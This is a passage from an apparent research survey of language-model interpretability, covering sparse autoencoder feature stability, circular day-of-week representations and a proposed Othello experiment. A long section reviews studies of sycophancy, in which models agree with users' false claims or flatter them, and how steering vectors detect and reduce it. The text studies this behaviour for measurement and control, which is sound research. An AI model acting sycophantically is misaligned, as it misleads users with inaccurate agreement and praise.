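A synthetic experiment shows that this can happen even to features that are atomic by construction. The experiment used 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane, and made each activation vector by adding eight features together. Autoencoders recovered the 80 features outside the plane from almost every seed. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same points in a plane. An unstable latent may therefore be one arbitrary choice among several and have no simpler parts.

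The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable latent in GPT-2. The subspace they found has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so it is much less restrictive than a plane.

Recurrence depends on what a network has learned. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, even though automatically written descriptions of those latents could still score well. But a recurring latent can still be a merged one. In the coloured-shapes example, the nine merged latents have the lowest penalty whichever training seed is used.

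*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) makes this possibility more plausible. The researchers trained autoencoders from three seeds on the small language model Pythia-70m and tried to predict from a single dictionary which latents would recur in the others. The best single predictor was *crowding*, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours. It had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often the latent was active.

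Lim and colleagues had expected latents in crowded regions to be less stable, not more, because there were more nearby directions to choose from. In a crowded region, an autoencoder from another seed might always have some direction close enough to count as a match, so they checked the matches by comparing activations. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation, so the matches seem to be real. Unstable latents could still be arbitrary directions in a shared subspace, because the check covered only latents that did recur.

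Peng and colleagues also expect merged latents to be crowded together. They cite a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in which latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and suggest that all three share a San Francisco component. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between latents for different letter prefixes fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. If shared components cause crowding, and crowded latents recur most across dictionaries, merged latents may be among the most reproducible.

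The seed studies also suggest a drawback to the advice to allow more active latents. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of latents that almost never recur from 5.3% to 11.8%. On Pythia-70m, 64% of latents recurred with $k = 64$ but only 3.4% with $k = 256$, although 256 active latents in a 512-dimensional space is not very sparse. A larger $k$ may keep "starts with a" active alongside "starts with ab" but make other latents less reproducible.

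### Atoms that are smaller than human concepts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two criteria for atoms that don't require several seeds. *Fidelity* measures how well a set of units reconstructs the network's activations. *Stability*, which here has nothing to do with recurrence, measures whether different combinations of units remain distinguishable. If each activation vector uses at most $K$ units and the largest overlap between two units is $\mu$, the combinations are guaranteed to be distinct when

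$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

With $K = 50$, the overlap must be below about 0.01. Few dictionaries meet this condition exactly, so Hu and colleagues score how much of the distribution of overlaps and active units satisfies it. They measure overlap with an adjusted inner product because rewriting the network in different coordinates changes the ordinary angle between two directions, even when the network's outputs stay the same.

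They also designed an autoencoder whose units activate only above a positive threshold or below a negative one. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.97 for fidelity and above 0.99 for stability. An autoencoder that kept the 50 largest activations scored 0.89 and 0.39. The second type resembles those in the prefix and seed studies, so a latent can recur reliably in a dictionary that scores poorly on distinguishability.

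However, these criteria can't identify the simplest parts, because both dictionaries for coloured shapes meet them. The nine merged latents reconstruct every input perfectly with $K = 1$, where the inequality only requires an overlap below 1. The six separate latents also reconstruct every input perfectly, with $K = 2$ and no overlap.

Hu and colleagues then compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings using small units called *sememes*. For each sememe, they looked for the single atom that best identified its words, then for the best combination of atoms from any layer. Only about 1% of sememes corresponded to a single atom, and most needed more than six.

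The combinations had higher F1 scores mainly because they covered more of the right words. This suggests that many atoms each account for some of the words under a sememe, much as separate latents might each account for stable discs on a different square. The human concept would then be a label for a collection of narrower features. But the search chose the combinations that maximised F1, so they could hardly score worse than the best single atom. F1 did not rise with the range of layers in the combination, which is evidence against overfitting from that range, but not against overfitting from the number of atoms.

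### Whether any dictionary is canonical

Leask and colleagues argued against canonical units in 2025, partly because they found that larger dictionaries contain novel latents. The atomic theory explains this finding, since the recovery principle predicts that such latents will appear.

The two sides disagree about which latents have parts. The meta-SAE work describes latents in a large dictionary, such as "Einstein", as sums of directions like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues describe latents in small dictionaries as sums of directions from a large one. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 is active for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which have separate latents in the largest dictionary. Writing one set of directions as sums of another doesn't show which set is simpler.

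They may both be right, because a dictionary can merge features in two ways. The "transform" latent covers several alternatives that rarely occur in the same text, so a small dictionary needs fewer entries. The "Einstein" latent combines properties that occur together, which reduces the number of active latents a sparse dictionary needs. When Leask and colleagues swapped groups of latents for their counterparts in a larger dictionary, the average number of active latents fell. Peng and colleagues instead allowed more active latents as their dictionaries grew, which their theory implies should reduce the merging of properties that occur together.

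Their largest Gemini dictionary has a latent for the saxophonist John Coltrane, which may be a counterpart to Einstein. The Coltrane latent is usually active together with a more general one for jazz, which usually accompanies one for music. A latent for one person can therefore coexist with latents for the categories that person belongs to. Nobody has yet tested whether Einstein separates in the same way in GPT-2 when a large dictionary is allowed more active latents.

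The evidence so far supports a substantial set of reproducible latents, but not a complete or unique list. It comes mostly from embeddings, which are the final output of their networks. Because no later layer takes them as input, these experiments can show that "starts with a" is an efficient unit for describing the vectors, but not that a network uses it as one.

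## Days of the week: a feature whose dimensions do not separate

Atomic features, like the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, take up one direction each, but some properties may need more. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and the months around another. A circle takes up two dimensions, and splitting it into two one-dimensional features would hide the order of the days, because neither coordinate shows it alone. If Monday is at the far right, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate.

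### When a feature counts as reducible

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector $f$ to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split this vector into two parts, $a$ and $b$,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

whose joint distribution $p$ has at least one of two forms:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b)$$

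The feature on the left is *separable* because its parts are statistically independent. The feature on the right is a *mixture*: $b$ is exactly zero in a share $w$ of cases, and $q$ describes the rest. A feature is *irreducible* if it has neither form at any rotation. Engels and colleagues treat latitude and longitude as two features because they are independent, even though they occur together in place names. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog is a mixture, because only one breed is active at a time.

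Real activations never fit these forms exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The *separability index* $S$ is the lowest mutual information between the parts across all rotations, or how many bits one part reveals about the other. If it is low, the feature is nearly separable. The *mixture index* $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band, and a high value means the feature is close to a mixture. The band's width depends on $\epsilon$ and on the points' typical distance from its centre line.

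The table shows the results of both formulas for simple shapes with evenly spread points and $\epsilon = 0.1$. In the cross, half the points lie on a horizontal axis and half on a vertical one.

| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Filled square | 0 bits | 0.11 |
| Cross | 1 bit | 0.52 |
| Circle | infinite | 0.22 |
| Seven equally spaced points on a circle | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |
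| Four equally spaced points on a circle | 0 bits | 0.50 |

A band along the cross's horizontal axis contains every point on that axis and a few near the centre of the other, which makes 52% of the total. The cross is therefore close to a mixture, even though its coordinates are not independent. On the circle, the best band lies just inside the rim and contains only 22% of the points. One coordinate also determines the other up to its sign, at every rotation, so the mutual information is infinite for exact coordinates. (Engels and colleagues sort the coordinates into 40 bins, which keeps it finite.)

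A feature can lie on a circle and still be reducible. Four equally spaced points, such as the seasons, are also the corners of a square, whose two coordinates vary independently. Seven isolated points do better on both scores, but they are still a mixture under the strict definition, because a line through Monday and Thursday contains those two days and misses the other five. It therefore matters whether a model also represents points on the circle between the days.

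Both scores depend only on how often each activation occurs, not on what later layers do with it. In Othello, the ownership of a1 and b1 gives the pair $(c, e)$ only four possible values, so the pair is a mixture whether or not the network computes stability from it.

### Finding the circles

A sparse autoencoder splits a circle across several latents. Two latents could span the plane, but both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. When Engels and colleagues gave an autoencoder ten latents for a single artificial circle, the latents spread out around it, and only some were active for each point. In real models, they therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions and looked at the shape each group produced.

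They found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small. A ranking that combined the two scores put these 9th, 28th and 15th. They inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B and found the days and months, but no other clearly irreducible features. They don't know why there were so few. In Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January.

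In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this spreading *tiling* because each latent covers one stretch of a curve. Autoencoders trained from different seeds may learn different tiles, as they did for the artificial features that shared a plane. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders often combine narrow tiles with latents that cover much of the curve, so the curve is hard to see in any one latent.

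### Using the circles for arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

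In the two larger models, the researchers found a plane in which the starting days lie on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's place on that circle and replaced the rest of the activation, outside the plane, with its average value. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions on and off the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

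The plane found with the autoencoder also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day within this plane raised the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for a word) to 2.01 above the old answer's, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted directly to the prompts. When they used both layer-8 planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

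Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The interventions show that the plane carries enough information to identify the day, but a model could read the day from the plane and then do the arithmetic some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, does this. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The months form a circle at the word "August". The model combines the two numbers at the end of the prompt in layer 18, but a circle does not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

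To test this, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activations that holds the sum in addition prompts such as "6+8=" and copied it into the activations for questions about months. The model then gave the corresponding month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied in the opposite direction, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month.

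The model does use multi-dimensional features in this calculation, but they are based on the decimal system rather than the calendar. It represents the sum with cycles of lengths such as 5, 10 and 20, which it also uses for ordinary addition. When the researchers removed 28 neurons that write to these cycles, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%.

### A ring or seven separate states

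Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle might represent time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

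Another experiment used prompts that ask for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, changed the predicted hour by about a minute. A change of the same size along a direction outside the plane shifted the hour by one to two hours. The model evidently stores the time of day in that direction.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had found much smoother changes. But they intervened close to the output, so few layers remained that could sharpen the differences between days.

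Prompts that expressed doubt about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", also left the gaps between weekdays empty, because the activation moved along a line from one of the two days to the centre instead of along the arc between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states, or spokes, than like a continuous ring. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify such states, and that the model's scores for the weekday names account for a substantial part of the pattern.

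If they are right, the weekday feature is a mixture under Engels and colleagues' strict definition, although it still looks fairly irreducible on the two scores.

### Shared and exclusive neurons

The neurons that produce the weekday features suggest another way to divide them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded an MLP's neurons on many tokens and approximated the resulting matrix $A$ as a product:

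$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and most of its weights are zero. The nonnegative entries of $Y$ show how strongly each group is active on each token. The seven groups for the days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each has some neurons of its own. The Saturday and Sunday groups share more neurons with each other than with the weekday groups.

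The researchers then gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the shared neurons or the neurons exclusive to one day. The table shows how this changed the logits for the day names. The averages in the third column are calculated from the published figures.

| Day | Own neurons: effect on that day | Own neurons: average effect on the other six | Shared neurons: effect on that day |
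|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 | +5.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 | +5.7 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 | +5.4 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 | +5.8 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 | +6.0 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 | +5.4 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 | +4.7 |

The shared neurons make every day more likely by a similar amount, while the exclusive neurons favour one day, in Tuesday's case mostly by suppressing the others. This is vector composition, because an MLP adds up the output vectors of its neurons. "Tuesday" is roughly "a day of the week" plus whatever distinguishes Tuesday from the other days. Amplifying neurons shows how they can affect the output, but it doesn't show that the model depends on them.

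This decomposition does not break up the circle. The shared part is common to all seven days, so it cannot encode their order. The order must come from relations between the exclusive parts, and the published figures show it only faintly. On average, a day's own neurons lowered the logits of the two neighbouring days by 1.2 and those of the other four by 1.8.

### The atomic reply

Peng and colleagues argue that circles are compatible with atomic features, because one-dimensional features can form a circle if their activations overlap. Suppose that each day has its own latent, with an activation of 1 on that day and 0.5 on the days before and after. The activations for Monday and Tuesday, listed from Monday's latent to Sunday's, are then

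$$(1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.5) \quad \text{and} \quad (0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The distance between these vectors is 1. It is 1.58 for days two apart and 1.73 for days three apart, so the days form a ring even if the latents' decoder directions are all perpendicular. Without the overlap, every pair of days would be 1.41 apart, and Tuesday would be no closer to Monday than to any other day.

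Peng and colleagues tested this idea on 366 dates, written as a month and a day. They used only the activations of 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary, not the decoder directions, so similarity between those directions could not produce the result. Principal component analysis of the activations recovered the kind of curved structure that appears in the full embeddings. The same analysis of eight colour latents also recovered this kind of structure for 374 colours. The researchers chose the latents by exploratory inspection, so the result shows that such sets exist but doesn't show how common they are.

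It also doesn't show that the 12 latents are atoms. Tiles on a continuous circle would overlap in the same way and rebuild the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues point out that any autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. A feature could even be irreducible in Engels and colleagues' sense and a sum of atoms in Peng and colleagues' sense, because overlapping latents are neither independent nor mutually exclusive.

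### What would separate the two accounts

The two accounts differ on how many dimensions the days need. A circle needs only two. Peng and colleagues require different small combinations of atoms to give different vectors, so no three atoms can lie in one plane. Their dictionaries allow enough active features that seven day atoms would have to span seven dimensions, or six after subtracting what all the days share.

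The interventions by Engels and colleagues support the circular feature, since changing only the position in the plane had almost the full effect in early layers. But a model could recognise a day from its position in the plane and also store it in other dimensions. Another experiment could fix the position in the plane at its average and change only the other dimensions to match a different day. If the answer changed to that day, the plane would not be the whole feature. If the answer stayed the same, separate atoms for the seven days would be hard to defend.

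The two accounts also differ on whether the seven days are special positions. On a continuous circle, a latent centred between Monday and Tuesday is as good a tile as one centred on Monday. If the days are atoms, removing the Monday latent should have a cleaner effect than removing a latent from a rotated set of tiles. Engels and colleagues considered a related definition, based on whether a model gives the same answer when it processes two parts separately and adds the results. They did not make it their main definition because it works only for a chosen set of prompts.

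The seven regions of low sensitivity suggest that the days are special, as they would be if each had its own atom. The prompts about doubt are harder to explain with atoms. If the Monday and Tuesday atoms were both active at half strength, the activation should lie between the two spokes, but Gupta and colleagues found it near one spoke or the other.

Weekdays may be too few to distinguish tiles from atoms, and Gupta and colleagues suggest studying continuous properties such as colour. One could train autoencoders from several seeds and compare where their latents divide the range of hues. Latents that recur at the same hues would suggest atoms, since tiles should divide the range in different places each time. But the recurrence might only reflect which colours are most common in the training data, so one would also have to check whether later layers respond to those hues separately.

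## Sycophancy in language models: one direction or several

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have often treated it as a single direction they can turn up or down. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue that agreeing with false claims and praising the user are separate behaviours inside the network, because they could change either one while barely affecting the other. They also distinguish agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, but the evidence for that distinction is weaker than it looks.

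### Directions from differences of means

To find a direction for a behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues run the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, average the activations in each set and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of texts and $h(x)$ is the activation vector for text $x$. Anything equally common in both sets cancels out. To *steer* the model, the researchers add $\alpha w$, a multiple of $w$, to the residual stream while the model writes.

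This method always returns one vector, however many features produced the difference. Suppose that agreeing with a false claim moves the activations from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and flattery moves them to $(0,1)$. A researcher labels 50 texts of each type "sycophantic" and compares them with 100 neutral texts at $(0,0)$. The difference of means is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the two directions. Every sycophantic text scores 0.5 along this vector and every neutral text scores 0, so the AUROC is 1. Adding twice the vector to a neutral text's activations moves them to $(1,1)$, which produces both behaviours. Both tests seem to confirm a single sycophancy direction, even though there are two separate ones. With 80 agreeing texts and 20 flattering ones, the vector would be $(0.8, 0.2)$, and adding it would mostly produce agreement.

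Splitting the data can cause the opposite error. Suppose two datasets share one sycophancy feature $s$, but the sycophantic texts also differ from the neutral ones in incidental wording, which adds $d_1$ in one dataset and $d_2$ in the other. The two directions are then $s + d_1$ and $s + d_2$. If $s$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular to each other, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are each twice as long as $s$, the directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, even though the network has one sycophancy feature.

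### Agreement with true and false claims

Vennemeyer and colleagues reduced the wording problem by using the same templates for every behaviour. In their arithmetic dataset, for example, a user states what they believe 18 − 12 to be and asks the model for its view. The responses vary in two ways:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
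| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Independently of this, some responses include praise, such as calling the user brilliant. The user is introduced as a mathematics professor, so praise for a simple subtraction is always excessive. Eight other datasets cover facts such as which country a city is in and what a Spanish word means. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answers correctly when the user makes no claim, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

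They recorded activations at the end of each response in five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rises moderately from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stays below 0.2 throughout. The other models show the same pattern.

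The early layers of Llama 3.3 70B seem to represent agreement without distinguishing true claims from false ones. In these layers, a classifier identified 19,958 of 20,000 disagreements but only 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements, and it misclassified most of the rest as genuine agreement. In late layers, it identified 9,251 of the 10,000 sycophantic agreements.

### Double dissociation by steering

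Different directions could still contribute to the same behaviour, so the next step was to steer along each one. The test comes from the study of brain injuries, where researchers look for a *double dissociation*. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs speaking but not understanding speech, and damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse. The first result alone would not show that the two abilities are separate, because speaking might simply be easier to disrupt. In a language model, the equivalent is that each of two behaviours can be changed without affecting the other.

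The table shows the average effect of steering across all layers, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of layers where the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in target | Largest change in another behaviour | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
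| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

These figures do not settle whether sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate directions, because a single direction for agreement in general would give the same results. Without steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. Steering upwards along a single direction would make the model accept false claims, but could not raise its agreement with true claims any further. Steering downwards would make it reject true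 claims, but could barely lower its agreement with false ones.

A further experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours before steering, and could still change the target behaviour selectively. If a single agreement direction produced all three behaviours, removing two of the directions should have left little of the third to steer with.

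They also tested Qwen3-30B on questions about common misconceptions. The model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its responses and with true claims in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with false claims by 0.9. Steering away from sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 points and with true claims by 0.2. The effects were selective but small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment.

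The evidence on praise has a different weakness, which is that the researchers tested only one kind of sentence. They had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the result was flattering. Steering towards agreement didn't make the model choose more flattering adjectives, but it might still make the model's ordinary answers more flattering.

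### Agreement and correctness as the simpler features

The two agreement directions may themselves be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose the network has one direction $A$ for "the response agrees with the user" and a perpendicular direction $C$ for "the response is correct", and no feature for sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared each behaviour with all the other responses. If the four types of response in the grid are equally common, the differences of means are

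$$w_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(A - C), \qquad w_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(A + C)$$

and their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w_{\text{syc}}, w_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{|A|^2 - |C|^2}{|A|^2 + |C|^2}$$

A similarity of 0.99 means that $C$ is 7% as long as $A$, and a similarity of 0.07 means that $C$ is 93% as long. The divergence between layers 10 and 25 could therefore come from the correctness signal growing stronger while the agreement signal stays the same.

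The steering results would follow too. The vector $A - C$ pushes the model to agree and to be wrong. Both pushes favour repeating the user's claim when it is false, but they oppose each other when it is true, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Steering against $A + C$ pushes the model to disagree and to be wrong. Both of these pushes lower genuine agreement, but they have opposing effects on sycophantic agreement. Two behaviours can therefore show a double dissociation even if they share both of their parts.

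This explanation is an inference from the study's design, and Vennemeyer and colleagues do not test it. If it is right, sycophantic agreement is label-only composition, like a "stability" that consists only of corner and edge features. To test it, one could learn a correctness direction from questions where the user makes no claim, and an agreement direction from matters of taste, where no answer is correct. If the sycophantic-agreement vector still steered the model selectively after both directions were removed, the network would probably have a more specific feature.

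### Later studies of the same question

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B with a pooled direction, the difference between all disagreeing and all agreeing activations. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. As expected from a direction for agreement in general, it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% to 20% depending on the comparison.

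Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement occupy different subspaces, although the steering vector overlaps about equally with both. The subspaces may differ partly because one set of activations came mostly from questions about taste and the other from questions about scientific facts.

Whether sycophancy has one direction or several may also depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. The steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on factual cases had an AUROC on opinion cases of 0.91 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama.

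Even in Llama, the dissociation was only partial. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual vector changed it by 19. Steering with both vectors at separately chosen strengths reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector. Part of this advantage may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one.

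Others have tried to divide sycophancy by motive. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) proposed that the sycophancy direction is a sum of directions for personality traits, but their preliminary evidence is only cosine similarities. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the same researchers used system prompts to give Gemma-2-9B three sycophantic personas, which sought to keep harmony, win approval or avoid conflict. Probes distinguished the personas with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

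Differences between the system prompts could produce that result even without three kinds of sycophancy. The researchers therefore also tested the model without a persona, in situations that put it under different kinds of social pressure. New probes reached 96.7% accuracy, but these situations also differed in wording. The three modes shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads, and removing the directions specific to a mode changed the output by less than 7%. The modes are easy to tell apart, but there is little evidence that the model depends on separate features for them.

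Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used sparse autoencoder latents instead. They had a model rewrite each response in steps, from strongly opposed to strongly sycophantic, and kept the latents whose average activation rose steadily toward either end. These include latents for formal honorifics and for grandiose claims of power. A sum of such latents can be used to score sycophancy even if the network never combines them. Some of the latents may only correlate with sycophancy, because rewriting a response to be more sycophantic also changes its style.

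A difference of means can also appear to find a direction where there is none. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Computed from 52 examples in a space of 1,536 dimensions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on those examples but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 and 0.55 in the two models. The same method had an AUROC of 1 when detecting whether the user had objected.

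This doesn't contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, who used larger models and steered on held-out examples. They also recorded activations after the response, when the model had already processed its own agreement, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil recorded them before the response. The signal may also lie elsewhere in the network. Aamir and Bin Adil report that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering worked in a few attention heads but poorly along probe directions in the residual stream.

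### Unmeasured side effects and shared causes

A double dissociation covers only the behaviours researchers measure. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed between 33% and 50% of the others. Cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects. Steering praise may therefore still change agreement, or the reverse, even though their directions are nearly perpendicular.

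The side effects also depended on which behaviour was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Steering strength matters too, since *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects generally grow with the intended effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues found selective effects at two strengths, but tracked only three behaviours.

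A perfect double dissociation would not rule out a shared cause earlier in the network. Suppose an early neuron computes "defer to the user", and later neurons copy its output to one direction for agreement and another for praise. Steering along either direction after that point changes only one behaviour, but silencing the early neuron reduces both. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes a related point about the brain, that double dissociations can emerge in distributed systems without separate components.

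In Vennemeyer and colleagues' study, steering began to work around layer 20, so the results provide little evidence about earlier layers. To look for a shared cause, one would have to change something earlier and measure both agreement and praise. One candidate is the framing of the prompt. When Buchan's prompt presented the exchange as a casual chat between friends, the model agreed with 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics, compared with 5% under a neutral prompt. If the friendly prompt also increased praise, one could copy its early-layer activations into a run with the neutral prompt and see whether agreement and praise rise together.

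## An experiment that could decide the stability question

The sycophancy study crossed agreement with correctness but left open whether sycophantic agreement was more than the combination of the two. An experimenter can similarly cross the owners of two neighbouring Othello discs, with the advantage that the rules determine in which of the four cases a disc is stable. The proposed experiment is new but uses published methods. It would first look for a signal that detectors for single squares cannot supply, then test whether later layers use it.

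### Labels that take colour into account

Du and colleagues labelled stability without regard to colour, so the boards need new labels. A disc is stable if the opponent can't flip it along any of the four lines through it: the row, the column and the two diagonals. It is safe along a line if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the board ends on one side of the disc;
- one of its neighbours on the line is a stable disc of the same colour;
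- every square on the line is occupied.

A program applies this rule repeatedly until it finds no more stable discs. Corner discs qualify in the first pass, and the discs they protect qualify after them. The rule also works away from the edges. If one player holds a1, a2, a3, b1 and b2, for example, all five discs are stable.

The rule never labels a disc stable by mistake, but it misses discs that are safe only because the opponent will never have a legal move on the square needed to flip them. The experimenter should therefore count a disc as unstable only if a search finds a sequence of legal moves that flips it, and leave out any disc that neither the rule nor the search settles.

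### The colour-match contrast

Take boards with discs on a1 and b1 and nothing on c1. If one player owns both discs, b1 is stable. If the owners differ, the owner of a1 can play c1 and flip b1. The four combinations of owners are mine–mine, yours–yours, mine–yours and yours–mine, with a1 first. The experimenter collects equally many boards of each and calculates

$$I = \frac{\bar p_{mm} + \bar p_{yy}}{2} - \frac{\bar p_{my} + \bar p_{ym}}{2}$$

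where $\bar p$ is the average strength of some signal in the network, such as the input to a latent. This *interaction term* is the average on boards where the colours match minus the average on boards where they don't.

If the signal is a sum of single-square detectors, it has the form $f(\text{owner of a1}) + g(\text{owner of b1})$. Each value of $f$ and $g$ then appears once on each side of the minus sign in the formula for $I$, so they cancel and $I = 0$. A stability feature gives a positive $I$. The numbers below are invented.

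| Signal | mine–mine | yours–yours | mine–yours | yours–mine | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 is occupied | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
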